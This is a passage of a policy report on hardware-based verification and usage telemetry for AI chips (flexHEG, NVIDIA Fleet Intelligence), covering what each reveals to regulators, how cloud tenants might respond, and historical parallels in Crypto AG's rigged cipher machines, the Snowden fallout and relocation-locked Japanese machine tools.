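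The timing of a report can reveal the run schedule. A certificate issued as soon as a model is finished shows when training ended, and a missing one may indicate a crash. Sending reports of a fixed size at fixed times would hide when training ended, but a failed chip would still leave a gap in the reports. The time and power the guarantee processor uses for cryptography must also not depend on the secrets it handles.

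If every chip signs its own result, the signatures let the regulator count the company's chips and track each one. A single certificate for the whole fleet would reveal less, as long as it left out the list of sessions.

One version of flexHEG would also expose the parallelism configuration. Before a job starts, each guarantee processor would request permission from an outside authority to send data to a list of other chips. This would give the authority a map of which chips could communicate, much like the one Huawei Cloud's engineers reconstructed from network records. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which each processor looks up the other chips' keys in a local table, so nobody outside receives the map.

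Failed checks may reveal the most about what a customer is doing. A compute total is simple arithmetic, but a check that classifies workloads by their activity will sometimes flag legitimate ones. The customer must then explain what it was doing or remain under the regulator's suspicion. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the customer could instead show that a different, harmless workload triggers the same false alarm. That might work for a known quirk of the classifier, but it would be harder if the alarm came from an unusual training method that the customer wanted to keep secret.

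Some rules are too vague for any automatic check. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip can't observe malicious intent, and that nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough. For such rules, they propose letting the regulator's representative read the detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what the representative can remember. But a skilled engineer could remember a good deal about a model's architecture.

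### Who controls the device that does the checking?

Unlike a telemetry agent, a guarantee processor may be able to read the model's weights from the chip's memory. The software behind a workload certificate needs the location of the weights. The customer has to trust that a device with this much access will report only the agreed result.

Customers could enforce part of that themselves by controlling the connection. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues ruled out "phoning home" without the owner's permission and review, and thought the chips could work without an outside network. The owner would inspect each certificate and pass it on. If certificates were limited to a kilobyte a day, smuggling out a model of 140 billion bytes would take over 380,000 years.

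A small secret could leak much sooner. The number of layers, their width and the number format would fit into fewer than 50 bits, while a typical digital signature has 512. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, and dishonest firmware could choose that number to encode hidden information. The signature would still be valid and look ordinary to the owner, so the owner also needs to know what firmware the device is running.

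On current AI chips, the maker usually writes the firmware and holds the key needed to approve it. Petrie and Aarne describe a processor on NVIDIA's GPUs that has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. They propose running the checks on a separate guarantee processor with a published design. Because this processor is small and doesn't need to be fast, publishing its design wouldn't expose the AI chip's trade secrets. Buyers could compile the firmware from the public code and check that it matches the firmware on the processor.

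Sharing the approval keys would stop any one party from changing the rule alone. But if three of five signatures are enough, three allied governments could impose a rule on the other two. If all five must sign, any one of them could block an urgent security fix. It would also be hard to prove that the key holders had never signed a secret update, because that would require evidence from every device that contained one of the keys.

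A separate key signs the results, and an outsider trusts that key because the hardware maker vouches for it. If the maker kept a copy of the key, or had to give one to a government, someone could forge certificates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests revoking the maker's keys and transferring authority, but treats key management with an untrusted designer as unsolved.

Whether someone can change the rule remotely depends on what the chip is for. If it only issues certificates, updates can be voluntary, since each certificate identifies the rule the chip used. If the chip has to enforce the latest rule, its owner could avoid a stricter version by never installing it. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose a license that expires, perhaps every three months, and requires a minimum firmware version. The license could arrive on a disk or through a one-way connection, so the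 chip doesn't have to send anything out. But whoever issues the licenses could shut the chip down by withholding the next one.

The designers once hoped to limit this power permanently. The 2024 report suggested that owners could always return to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size. But nobody could fix a security flaw in those rules without the owners' cooperation. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought firm restrictions on future updates were most likely infeasible in early versions, partly because someone would have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for firmware to recognize one. They concluded that the best way to preserve the owner's privacy was probably to use the chips only for verification, with no forced updates. A government could still order the owner to hand over the certificates.

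Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with this approach. To check a finished chip, engineers strip away its layers one at a time, photograph each under an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometers across, and the inspection destroys the chip.

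Buyers would therefore inspect a random sample. If 1 percent of a shipment had been altered, examining 300 chips would miss every altered one about 5 percent of the time. Inspection destroys the chips, so with H100s at $30,000 each, the sample alone would cost $9 million, though separate guarantee processors would be much cheaper to destroy. Sampling also wouldn't help if the published design contained an unrecognized weakness. Both sides could review the design together, or run guarantee processors from three manufacturers side by side and accept the majority's answer, but a subtle flaw might still get through, and governments have unknowingly bought secretly weakened equipment before.

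Even a chip built as designed needs protection from tampering after delivery. Full flexHEG calls for an enclosure that erases the keys inside if anyone breaks in. In April 2025, only four cryptographic devices on sale had the top US rating for physical security. Petrie and Aarne thought that a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures. An AI chip is also harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat.

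For early versions, they recommend seals, locks and cameras that make tampering visible, without trying to make it impossible. An attacker might defeat some of the seals, but would struggle to do so on thousands of chips without anyone noticing. Repairs complicate this because someone has to open the machines to replace failed parts, which creates a chance to tamper. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. Sealing spare chips inside each enclosure would reduce the number of repairs, but the customer would have to pay for chips that sat idle until others failed.

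## Would companies that rent AI chips accept built-in usage reporting?

Most tenants would probably accept a signed report of a chip's location and whether its firmware is genuine, but companies that train their own models have good reason to refuse anything as detailed as per-kernel counters. Both judgments rest on indirect evidence, because nobody appears to have published a survey of tenants about chip telemetry. Most public statements come from cloud operators, resellers and trade groups, whose interests differ from tenants'.

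### The operator agrees, and the tenant is measured

Under NVIDIA's November 2026 requirement, a neocloud installs the agent and gets a dashboard, help with export audits and continued access to chips. The readings describe the tenant's work, but the tenant is not a party to this arrangement between NVIDIA and the neocloud. If anyone asks for the tenant's consent, it will be through a clause in its contract with the neocloud.

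The operator's consent isn't entirely free either. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that NVIDIA wants neoclouds to disclose their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. NVIDIA declined to comment. A neocloud without chips has nothing to rent out, so few could realistically refuse.

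Customer lists would also make the telemetry more revealing, even though it doesn't include tenants' names. Suppose a neocloud has told NVIDIA that one customer needs 4,000 GPUs and no other needs more than 500. If 4,000 GPUs on one network then become busy and idle together, NVIDIA can guess whose training run it is. There is no report that NVIDIA combines the two sources, but a tenant would want a promise that it won't.

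A large tenant has some bargaining power. Renting 5,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs about $88 million a year, and a neocloud would do a lot to keep that customer. But the neocloud can offer only what it controls, such as a shorter retention period or a restricted dashboard. It can't waive NVIDIA's requirement without risking its supply of chips.

Tenants who rent whole GPUs have more control over reporting, because the reporting agent may have to run inside their own virtual machine. They could also ask for confidential computing, which turns off the performance counters. Even then, the neocloud could supply most of what an export audit needs, unless NVIDIA also insisted on the activity readings.

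### What clouds already see and promise

Every cloud provider has to record how many chips a customer used and for how long to bill them. It also monitors for failing hardware and abuse. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, cites an industry description of "automated processes to analyze metadata and compare account usage to historical behavior".

According to BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, many providers restrict their own access to customers' data, and many contracts forbid access except in narrow circumstances. These restrictions probably protect weights and training data better than they protect telemetry. A tenant uploads its training data, but the operator's equipment generates the record of how hard a chip worked, so a clause about "customer data" might not cover that record, depending on how the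 contract defines the term.

Cloud companies also share some information with other companies. In a privacy notice that it replaced in February 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said it hired outside companies to deliver hardware, analyze data and do other jobs on its behalf (AWS, 2025). Unlike those contractors, NVIDIA would also use the readings for its own purposes.

American law makes it harder for computing providers to share customer records with the government than with private parties. According to CDT (2024), a digital rights group, the Stored Communications Act protects customer records held by companies that provide computing services to the public, which usually include cloud providers. BSA's comments explain that an agency needs a subpoena for basic details such as a name and address, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. But a provider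 may give records other than content to "any person other than a governmental entity".

A US cloud that couldn't freely send activity readings to the Commerce Department could therefore probably send them to NVIDIA. It isn't clear that the act would still protect the readings once NVIDIA had them, because NVIDIA's customer is the cloud, not the tenant. The act also allows disclosure with consent, so one sentence in a rental contract might remove the protection. NVIDIA's requirement covers only neoclouds outside the United States, which may be subject to quite different laws.

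### What cloud companies said in 2024

The closest thing to a public debate on usage reporting took place in 2024. That January, the Department of Commerce proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have included the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and details of the customer's training practices. The department had not finalized the rule as of March 2025.

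The industry disliked the Commerce Department's proposal. Eleven trade associations warned in a letter that the AI reports would undermine trust in US clouds (CCIA, 2024). Microsoft objected to "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, 2024). Several commenters predicted that customers would leave. AWS thought they might move to foreign clouds or to less secure machines of their own (Friedman, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, 2024). ITIF, a technology think tank, made a similar prediction about law-abiding foreign customers (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

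These stated positions come from companies that would have had to pay for compliance, and from their trade groups and allies. i2Coalition estimated that identity checks alone would cost some smaller firms over $1 million. CSET (2024), the Georgetown research center, had no cloud business to protect but still warned that the rule could push AI developers, good and bad, toward non-US providers. The rule never took effect, so nobody found out how many customers would have left.

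The 2024 proposal put the burden on American clouds, which made foreign ones more attractive. The new NVIDIA requirement would push tenants the other way because it covers neoclouds outside the United States. A tenant who objects could move to an American provider, if its country's rules and its budget allow. It could also buy its own chips or rent another chipmaker's accelerators, though moving a large training program to a different type of chip takes a lot of engineering.

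The trade groups also argued that cloud providers couldn't see enough to file the reports. BSA wrote that providers lack the technical ability to tell why a customer is using a large amount of computing, and i2Coalition made much the same point. This may be true of a small web host, but it is no longer convincing for a large cloud provider. Huawei Cloud's engineers worked out tenants' parallelism configurations from network records, and Rahman and Tajdari detected training from basic readings. The claim also deserves some skepticism because a provider that admits it can see such things may end up with a duty to report them.

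Industry groups proposed relying on customers' own statements instead. BSA suggested that foreign customers report their computing use to the government once it passed a fixed threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations. The cloud provider would only check that the customer had filed the report. i2Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own certification. BSA also wanted the reports to cover only the amount of computing, not training practices. Self-reporting is easy to cheat, but BSA's version asks for roughly the same information as a summary attestation, in which hardware would supply the proof that self-reporting lacks.

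### What companies have actually done

Over 100,000 GPUs were already running Fleet Intelligence when NVIDIA announced the requirement. Operators had adopted it, though some may have needed to join to keep their status as NVIDIA partners. The figure isn't evidence that any of their tenants agreed to it or knew about it.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller that does business in Malaysia. He complained that the new US export rules delay honest customers and risk "vilifying an entire region". He said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approval for GPUs. This is a statement of intent from someone who needs those approvals, and none of his quoted remarks address what the readings might reveal about a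 customer's work.

The best evidence of customers acting on confidentiality concerns comes from AI services. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a report that some large companies were limiting which AI models their employees could use, and for which tasks. The concerns go back to June, when Anthropic changed its policy to allow it to retain customers' data from its Fable model. Anthropic said it did this only to check for misuse.

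Prompts can contain source code and business plans, so they are far more sensitive than a chip's average utilization, and a company that guards its prompts might not care about telemetry at all. But these customers' objections are still relevant to telemetry, because Anthropic's safety reason for keeping the data didn't satisfy them. Some also worried about metadata, partly because they couldn't find out exactly what the AI companies collected. OpenAI's explanation that it uses metadata "to better understand how our services are used" is vague. NVIDIA has been more specific and published its list of telemetry fields.

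NVIDIA itself is among the companies reported to be limiting their use of AI services, which makes it harder for NVIDIA to dismiss similar worries from its own customers. According to the report, companies are restricting certain models and tasks rather than abandoning AI services. Tenants might respond to telemetry similarly, by keeping their most secret training on chips they own and renting monitored chips for everything else.

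### Three tenants with different secrets

Frontier developers have the most to lose from usage reporting. Detailed telemetry can expose their number formats, parallelism configurations and custom kernels, which may have taken years to develop. Even one-second averages could show a rival roughly how large a developer's next model is and when training ended. A developer might accept reporting a monthly compute total, particularly if the law already required it to disclose one. O'Gara and colleagues, who favor hardware-based verification, concede that designers won't always be able to satisfy every preference of frontier developers.

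An enterprise running a public model has much less to hide. Anyone can look up the architecture, so a rival gains nothing by inferring it from memory traffic. The sensitive information is how much the company uses the model. If the load on its chips doubles in six months, its customer numbers may have doubled too, which an investor or competitor would like to know. Reporting only weekly averages, after a delay of a few months, would address most of this concern.

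A bank or hospital would worry mainly about the privacy of its customers or patients. Ding and colleagues inferred which illness a prompt was about from the number of threads in each kernel, so a hospital should refuse to let anyone export a log of kernel launches. Reporting only one average per second would reveal almost nothing about a patient. The hospital's lawyers might still object, because they may have to account for every outside company that receives data from its systems, even if NVIDIA receives only harmless readings.

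### Does trusting the cloud settle the matter?

One argument for telemetry is that tenants already trust cloud operators with much more sensitive information than a utilization figure. Unless a tenant uses confidential computing, the operator may be able to read the model itself from memory. Some operators even compete with their tenants. Google and Microsoft, for example, both rent chips to AI developers and build their own AI models.

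But a tenant chose its cloud and can sue it or leave, whereas NVIDIA and the US government would be new recipients with other interests. NVIDIA decides who gets scarce chips, sells to the tenant's rivals, and could use data on customers' kernels to improve its own software. Martin reports that NVIDIA is also setting up a team to examine the national security risks of its products, services and customers. The US government can deny a license or open an investigation. Each neocloud sees only its own tenants, but NVIDIA would hold records from many neoclouds in one place, which would make it a more attractive target for spies.

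This reply is weak against a location check, which tells NVIDIA little about the tenant, but strong against per-kernel counters. The cloud itself doesn't normally collect those, so a tenant can't be said to have already accepted that exposure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is similarly cautious about hardware monitoring in general, concluding that it could protect confidential information, but that nobody has proven it at scale and a careless version could threaten users' interests.

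### The terms that would matter

The table compares Fleet Intelligence, as NVIDIA's published documents describe it, with what a cautious tenant might ask for.

| Term | Fleet Intelligence | What a tenant might want |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | A published list that includes activity readings | Only identity, firmware and location for an export audit |
| Purpose | Fleet health, export audits, models that predict failures | No use in allocating chips, setting prices or designing products |
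| Notice | No mention of telling tenants | Notice before signing and before any new recipient gets access |
| Retention | 365 days by default, which the operator can change | Deletion soon after the check is complete |
| Audit | Anyone can inspect the agent's code | An outside auditor who can also check how NVIDIA uses the data |

Limiting telemetry to fixed fields would probably help most, since nobody can misuse readings that never leave the data center. Limiting retention would help less. BSA wanted the 2024 rule to require clouds to keep customer records for at most 90 days instead of two years, but 90 days of telemetry would still cover an entire 30-day training run. A short limit mainly reduces how much data someone could obtain through a hack or a later court order.

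Liability for leaks is the hardest contract term to write. If a rival learned from leaked readings that 4-bit training worked at a certain scale, it would adopt the technique, and the tenant might never find out that a leak was the reason. Even a tenant who suspected a leak would struggle to prove it or estimate the loss. A fixed payment for any unauthorized disclosure, whether or not the tenant could show a loss, would be easier to enforce.

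The neocloud can't deliver most of these terms alone. It can promise to tell tenants about the agent and to choose a short retention period, but its contract with them doesn't bind NVIDIA. A tenant that wanted to limit how NVIDIA used the readings would need a promise from NVIDIA that the tenant could enforce.

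## What did the Crypto AG affair teach buyers of foreign equipment?

A government that buys foreign equipment has to decide whether the maker's description of it is true. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, gave its customers a false description for decades. Governments used its machines to encrypt messages to their embassies, armies and spies. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company, which sold weakened machines to many of its customers.

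The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF (German) and SRF (Swiss) revealed Crypto AG's ownership in February 2020. Miller's *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (2020) drew on a CIA history finished in 2004 and a BND oral history from 2008. People proud of the operation produced both documents, so their claims about its success deserve some caution. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) then questioned 32 current and former officials. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found no reason to doubt that the CIA history was genuine, although some of the history's details about Switzerland were wrong.

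### A Swiss company with secret owners

Boris Hagelin, Crypto's founder, agreed over dinner in Washington in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, later sabotaged the machines themselves by designing the cipher inside the H-460, Crypto's first electronic model. Miller dates that machine to 1967, while Crypto Museum's *H-460* gives 1970.

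In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid their names. Annual sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to over 51 million in 1975. In September 1993 the BND agreed to sell its half to the CIA for $17 million, and the CIA kept the company until its breakup in 2018.

Counts of the victims vary. According to Miller, more than 120 countries used Crypto equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s, but the files name only about 62. Prix Europa's *Cryptoleaks*, a summary of SRF's film, puts the number of countries that bought manipulated devices at over 100. Not every customer was a victim, because Crypto also made secure versions for a few favored governments, including Switzerland's.

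The Crypto machines yielded valuable intelligence. At times in the 1980s, they accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. According to the CIA history, 80 to 90 percent of Iran's messages were readable.

### How a weak cipher can look strong

An electronic cipher machine turns a secret key into a long stream of random-looking numbers and adds the next number in the stream to each letter of the message. The recipient's machine has the same key, so it produces the same stream and subtracts the numbers. The message is safe only if nobody else can predict the stream and the machine never reuses any part of it.

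In the 1960s an NSA analyst, Peter Jenks, realized that a circuit could produce a stream of numbers that seemed random and endless but repeated fairly soon. Suppose the stream's next number is 11 and the letter to be encrypted is H, the eighth in the alphabet. The machine adds them and sends 19. When the stream repeats, the machine adds 11 again, to an E, the fifth letter, and sends 16. An eavesdropper doesn't know the 11, but 19 minus 16 is 3, which is also the difference between H and E. Subtracting one encrypted message from the other therefore removes the stream and leaves the difference between two ordinary texts. Codebreakers can then work out both texts by guessing common words.

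A customer would struggle to notice this. Standard tests check whether every number comes up equally often and whether neighboring numbers are related. A stream that repeats only after ten million numbers can pass those tests on its first million.

A designer can also cut the number of keys that an eavesdropper has to try. GEA-1, a 1998 cipher for mobile data, is a clear example, though it had nothing to do with Crypto AG. *Intentional Flaw in GPRS Encryption Algorithm GEA-1* (Schneier, 2021) explains that GEA-1's key is 64 bits long but gives only 40 bits of protection, because the cipher's parts interact in a way that is very unlikely to be accidental. At a billion guesses a second, trying every key would take about 585 years for a 64-bit key but 18 minutes for a 40-bit key.

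According to the BND history, Crypto's rigged ciphers had to pass the usual statistical tests, and the flaw had to look like human error if anyone found it. Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines, adds that the NSA often weakened a cipher just enough to break it with a supercomputer, assuming that other countries didn't have one.

Crypto AG's machines did not secretly transmit anything, so a customer who monitored one for unexplained signals would have found none. The NSA still had to intercept each message by radio or cable, as any eavesdropper would.

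### The warnings and what they cost

Crypto's customers had several reasons to be suspicious before 2020.

| Year | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | After Syria complained about its machines, an engineer apparently fixed their weaknesses | The NSA could no longer read Syria's messages, and Crypto fired the engineer |
| 1982 | Argentina suspected that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War | Crypto blamed an old speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying |
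| 1986 | President Reagan described messages between Libya and its East Berlin embassy | Iran, which also used Crypto machines, grew suspicious but did not act for six years |
| 1992 | Iran arrested the Crypto salesman Hans Bühler | Iran released him after nine months and resumed buying almost immediately |
| 1994–95 | Swiss television and the *Baltimore Sun* reported on Crypto's links to intelligence agencies | At least six countries canceled or suspended contracts |

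Bühler didn't know that the machines were rigged. Crypto paid Iran $1 million for his release, with money the BND secretly provided. He returned to Switzerland in January 1993, lost his job that spring, and began telling journalists about his suspicions.

The Swiss federal police questioned Bühler again in 1994, along with 20 other people connected with the company. Only two of them could describe any manipulation. In May 1995 the police reported that they could not establish who owned Crypto. GPDel found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 but told the police it had no evidence that foreign agencies were behind the company.

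Argentina, Italy, Egypt, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that canceled or suspended contracts. Saudi Arabia had been Crypto's biggest customer in 1981. By the mid-1990s, according to the CIA history, only American money kept the company open. The scandal was probably only part of the reason, because Crypto had already lost money in several years of the 1980s, and customers were switching from encryption machines to software.

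### Why so many buyers stayed

Nobody outside the operation could prove the sabotage. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research and development told the Swiss police that German and American agencies owned the company and had it weaken machines for export. Swiss army specialists wanted to test one of those machines but couldn't get one until 1982, from a neighboring country. A year later, they concluded they could neither prove nor rule out manipulation. They had found a mismatch between the machine's circuits and its user documentation, which could have been a sign of sabotage or a mistake.

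Crypto's own engineers did better because they had access to the designs. Two of them, Mengia Caflisch and Jürg Spörndli, became convinced they could break one model by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text. Managers discouraged questions about such weaknesses, and once told a group of researchers that the company wasn't entirely free to do what it wanted. The researchers took this to mean that the German government was imposing limits.

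Switching suppliers might not have helped. Swissinfo's *Second Swiss firm allegedly sold encrypted spying devices* reports allegations that Omnisec, one of Crypto's largest competitors, also had ties to US intelligence. GPDel confirmed that another Swiss manufacturer, which it didn't name, had sold insecure devices to the Swiss government, including its intelligence services. Crypto also ran smear campaigns against rivals and bribed officials, and one executive flew to Riyadh with ten Rolex watches in his luggage.

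Some governments never got around to replacing their machines. Others may have decided that a weakened machine was good enough. If a country mainly feared a neighbor that had no supercomputer, a cipher that only the NSA could break would still have stopped the neighbor from reading its messages. Whatever the reason, their continued purchases weren't evidence that they trusted the company.

The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto's Western ties, so they never bought from the company. This protected their own messages, but the United States still learned a good deal from what other countries wrote about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing.

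### What governments did after 2020

Most of the countries that had been spied on kept quiet. Swissinfo suggests that any comment would have been an admission of their own negligence. Miller found Crypto products still in use in more than a dozen countries in early 2020.

Switzerland drew the clearest lesson, though it had received only secure machines from Crypto. GPDel concluded that the Swiss government should buy encryption equipment only from Swiss-owned companies that develop and make it in Switzerland, and should employ enough experts to test it. Swiss ownership alone would not be enough, since Crypto had looked thoroughly Swiss. The network engineer Christian Huitema (2020) similarly wrote on a cryptography mailing list that buying from a neutral country doesn't guarantee protection from the CIA.

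That advice is hard to follow even for a rich country. While the Swiss army still depended on Crypto's successor companies, the government suspended their general export licenses and then postponed decisions on individual sales. GPDel criticized both steps and thought too little attention had gone to keeping a domestic supplier in business. Almost no country has a domestic supplier of advanced AI chips to protect.

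### What the Snowden disclosures cost American companies

The Snowden leaks are a better guide to how much a loss of trust costs an industry than the Crypto affair, because Crypto was too small and secretive to show it. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance, including its collection of data from American internet companies.

In August 2013 ITIF estimated the damage to American cloud companies at $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years, assuming they would lose 10 or 20 percent of the foreign market to competitors. The research firm Forrester also counted outsourcing and customers inside the United States, and suggested that the total could reach $180 billion by 2016, about a quarter of the industry's revenue.

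The larger forecast was far too high. Amazon's cloud revenue grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. It might have grown even faster without Snowden, but there was no sign of customers leaving in large numbers. In 2015 Forrester itself concluded that the damage was much smaller than people had feared, partly because customers were taking charge of their own encryption instead of leaving. ITIF disagreed and wrote that year that losses would probably far exceed $35 billion because the damage had spread beyond the cloud. It gave examples of lost business but no new calculation.

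Those losses were real, but it is hard to separate Snowden's effect from other causes:

- **Cisco**, which makes network equipment, reported in November 2013 that quarterly orders had fallen 18 percent in China, 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia. But orders had also fallen 18 percent in India and Mexico, so a general slowdown probably explains part of the drop. Reuters later reported that Cisco had 60 products on a Chinese government purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. China was also trying to promote its own manufacturers.
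- **Boeing** lost a $4.5 billion order for Brazilian fighter jets to Sweden's Saab in December 2013. A Brazilian official blamed the NSA, but Saab's plane was also cheaper.
- **Verizon** lost a contract to provide network services to the German government in 2014. The interior ministry openly cited concerns about surveillance.

In all three cases, the buyer was a government or under strong government influence. Private customers were less willing to pay for protection. In 2015 Microsoft announced a separate German cloud in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary would control access to customers' data. It cost more and offered fewer features than Microsoft's ordinary cloud, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018.

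### Is declared telemetry any different?

NVIDIA publishes a list of what its Fleet Intelligence service collects, so customers can take that into account when deciding whether to buy the chips. Crypto AG's customers never had that choice, because they didn't know that anyone else could read their messages.

The harm from telemetry is also different. The only purpose of Crypto AG's machines was to keep messages secret, and the rigged ones let the NSA read the full text. A GPU that reports its tensor activity still trains models as well as before, and its readings would not contain the model's weights.

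Publishing the details also lets outsiders check the agent against them. If someone caught it sending a field that wasn't on the list, NVIDIA would have to explain why. Still, a mismatch doesn't prove bad faith. NVIDIA's two descriptions of its NVLink readings conflict, and the reason is almost certainly innocent. The Swiss specialists couldn't tell whether the mismatch they found in 1983 was innocent.

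The case for suspicion is that examining declared telemetry can't show whether a chip has undeclared functions. The agent's open code doesn't cover the chip's firmware or its transistors, of which an H100 has roughly 80 billion. Nvidia denies that its GPUs have backdoors, but Crypto's executives also denied the accusations against them, and according to the CIA history, one chief executive's television appearance may have saved the operation. So even if no backdoor exists, a foreign buyer has reason to ask for evidence, as China did when it questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip.

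Monitoring network traffic would catch only some hidden functions. A chip that secretly reported usage would have to send the data out of the building, and a careful operator might notice. If a chip's encryption keys instead had only 40 bits of real strength, it would send nothing unusual and would pass ordinary tests. It would appear to support confidential computing, but anyone who knew the flaw and could intercept the encrypted data could read it.

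Sabotage on this scale would probably be harder to hide at NVIDIA than at Crypto AG, which had about 250 employees in the mid-1970s. Far more engineers work on NVIDIA's products, and independent researchers buy its GPUs and look for leaks. But many Crypto AG employees had suspicions, and the operation survived for decades because nobody with proof made it public. Swiss specialists also examined a cipher machine without reaching a conclusion, and a modern GPU is far more complicated.

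A buyer that tests the hardware should test chips from its own shipments. Crypto AG sold its Swiss customers a different version of its machines from the one it sold other governments, so even an honest recommendation from a Swiss customer would have been worthless to those governments.

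## How have buyers treated machine tools that detect their own relocation?

Since at least 2001, Japanese companies have sold machine tools that stop working when somebody moves them. The companies announce this function, and some machines carry a warning plate, whereas Crypto AG kept its machines' weakness secret. Some owners have complained about delays, and some makers have complained about costs. Nobody appears to have published sales figures showing how many buyers the function put off.

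Machine tools cut or grind metal into parts. A program guides the cutting tool on a computer-controlled (CNC) model. A five-axis model can tilt the tool or the workpiece as well as slide it, so it can cut complex curved shapes. King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* explains that such machines could make parts for uranium centrifuges and ballistic missiles, or shape the fissile core of a basic nuclear bomb. Japanese companies therefore need a license from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to export them.

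### How the detector works

*Relocation detection method and relocation detection unit* (Ono, 2014), a patent held by the German-Japanese maker DMG Mori, describes a detector that uses an acceleration sensor. Adding up acceleration over time gives speed, and adding up speed gives distance. The detector calculates one or more of these sums, applies a fixed correction and registers a relocation if the result exceeds a preset limit. The correction presumably stops small errors from building up into a false alarm.

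An acceleration sensor can't tell where the machine has gone, so DMG Mori also uses GPS. According to DMG MORI's *Export Control*, unlocking a machine takes three steps:

1. The company's export-control staff register the coordinates of the planned site and the name of the employee who will visit it.
2. The employee takes a new GPS reading at the site.
3. If the two locations match, the employee can unlock the machine. After an unauthorized move, it stays off.

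Mazak, another large Japanese maker, announced a simpler system in 2007. The company issues the owner a new passcode to enter for each move, according to IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007).

METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), a notice on buyers' duty to ask for consent, set a minimum standard. The maker must guarantee that the machine will stop working if it is moved to another factory, another building on the same site or another floor of the same building. The maker keeps the password and needs the exporter's agreement before giving it to anyone.

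The resulting records are short. DMG Mori holds a location and an employee's name, and Komatsu asks for the owner's name and the machine's location in its *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines*. None of these companies mentions collecting the owner's cutting programs, materials or hours of use.

### From a maker's choice to a condition of some sales

Vernyi's *Machine Tools as WMDs* reports that Marubeni Citizen-Cincom fitted relocation detectors to machines for Asian countries in 2001 and to all its new machines from April 2007. Mazak began fitting them to every new machine later that year, to prevent resale to countries and companies under American or Japanese export bans.

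Japanese exporters were under pressure at the time. In June 2007 a court convicted four former executives of Mitutoyo, which makes precision measuring devices, of export violations. Toki and Lieggi (2008) report that police raided Horkos, a machine tool maker, the following summer on suspicion of illegal exports.

METI encouraged the devices, first with praise and then with lighter paperwork. Buyers of controlled machines normally had to promise to get the exporter's consent before moving them. Under the 2010 notice, which replaced a similar one from 2009, buyers of machines with detectors could exclude from that promise any move within the same country that didn't change the machine's owner or user. They still needed the maker's password after such a move, so the concession saved them a formality without giving them much more freedom.

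In March 2014 METI went further and made the detector a condition of "stock sales" to some regions. In a stock sale, the maker ships a machine to a local dealer before anyone has ordered it, so METI can't examine the final customer in advance. A year later, the industry's export-control center, CISTEC, asked METI to drop the condition for seven places, including Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam (*東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて*, 2015).

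The latest benefit of having a relocation detector is a wider choice of export licenses. In May 2025, METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) listed machine tools with detectors among the goods the ministry was adding, for some destinations, to a type of bulk license, which covers many shipments at once.

These METI documents tie the detector to particular sales and privileges but do not require it on every exported machine. DMG Mori says it has nevertheless fitted the detector to all its machines worldwide since January 2024, according to *High Priority for War* (2026), an investigation by the Ukrainian research center StateWatch. Most public information about the devices comes from DMG Mori, Mazak and trade groups, so less is available about other makers' devices, such as Okuma's.

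### What owners and sellers complained about

Brian Papke, Mazak's American president, admitted that some customers might be reluctant to buy. According to Vernyi's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, Papke thought some buyers might worry about resale value but said such feedback wouldn't deter the company.

Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* (2014) publicized the best-known complaint from an owner, a thread on a machinists' forum. The owner of a Mori Seiki milling machine reported that any move shut it down until the maker supplied an unlock code, which could take a month. This would be expensive for workshops that rearrange their machines to suit each job. If the owner's account is right, the lock was more sensitive than METI's standard required, because the standard covers only moves off the original floor.

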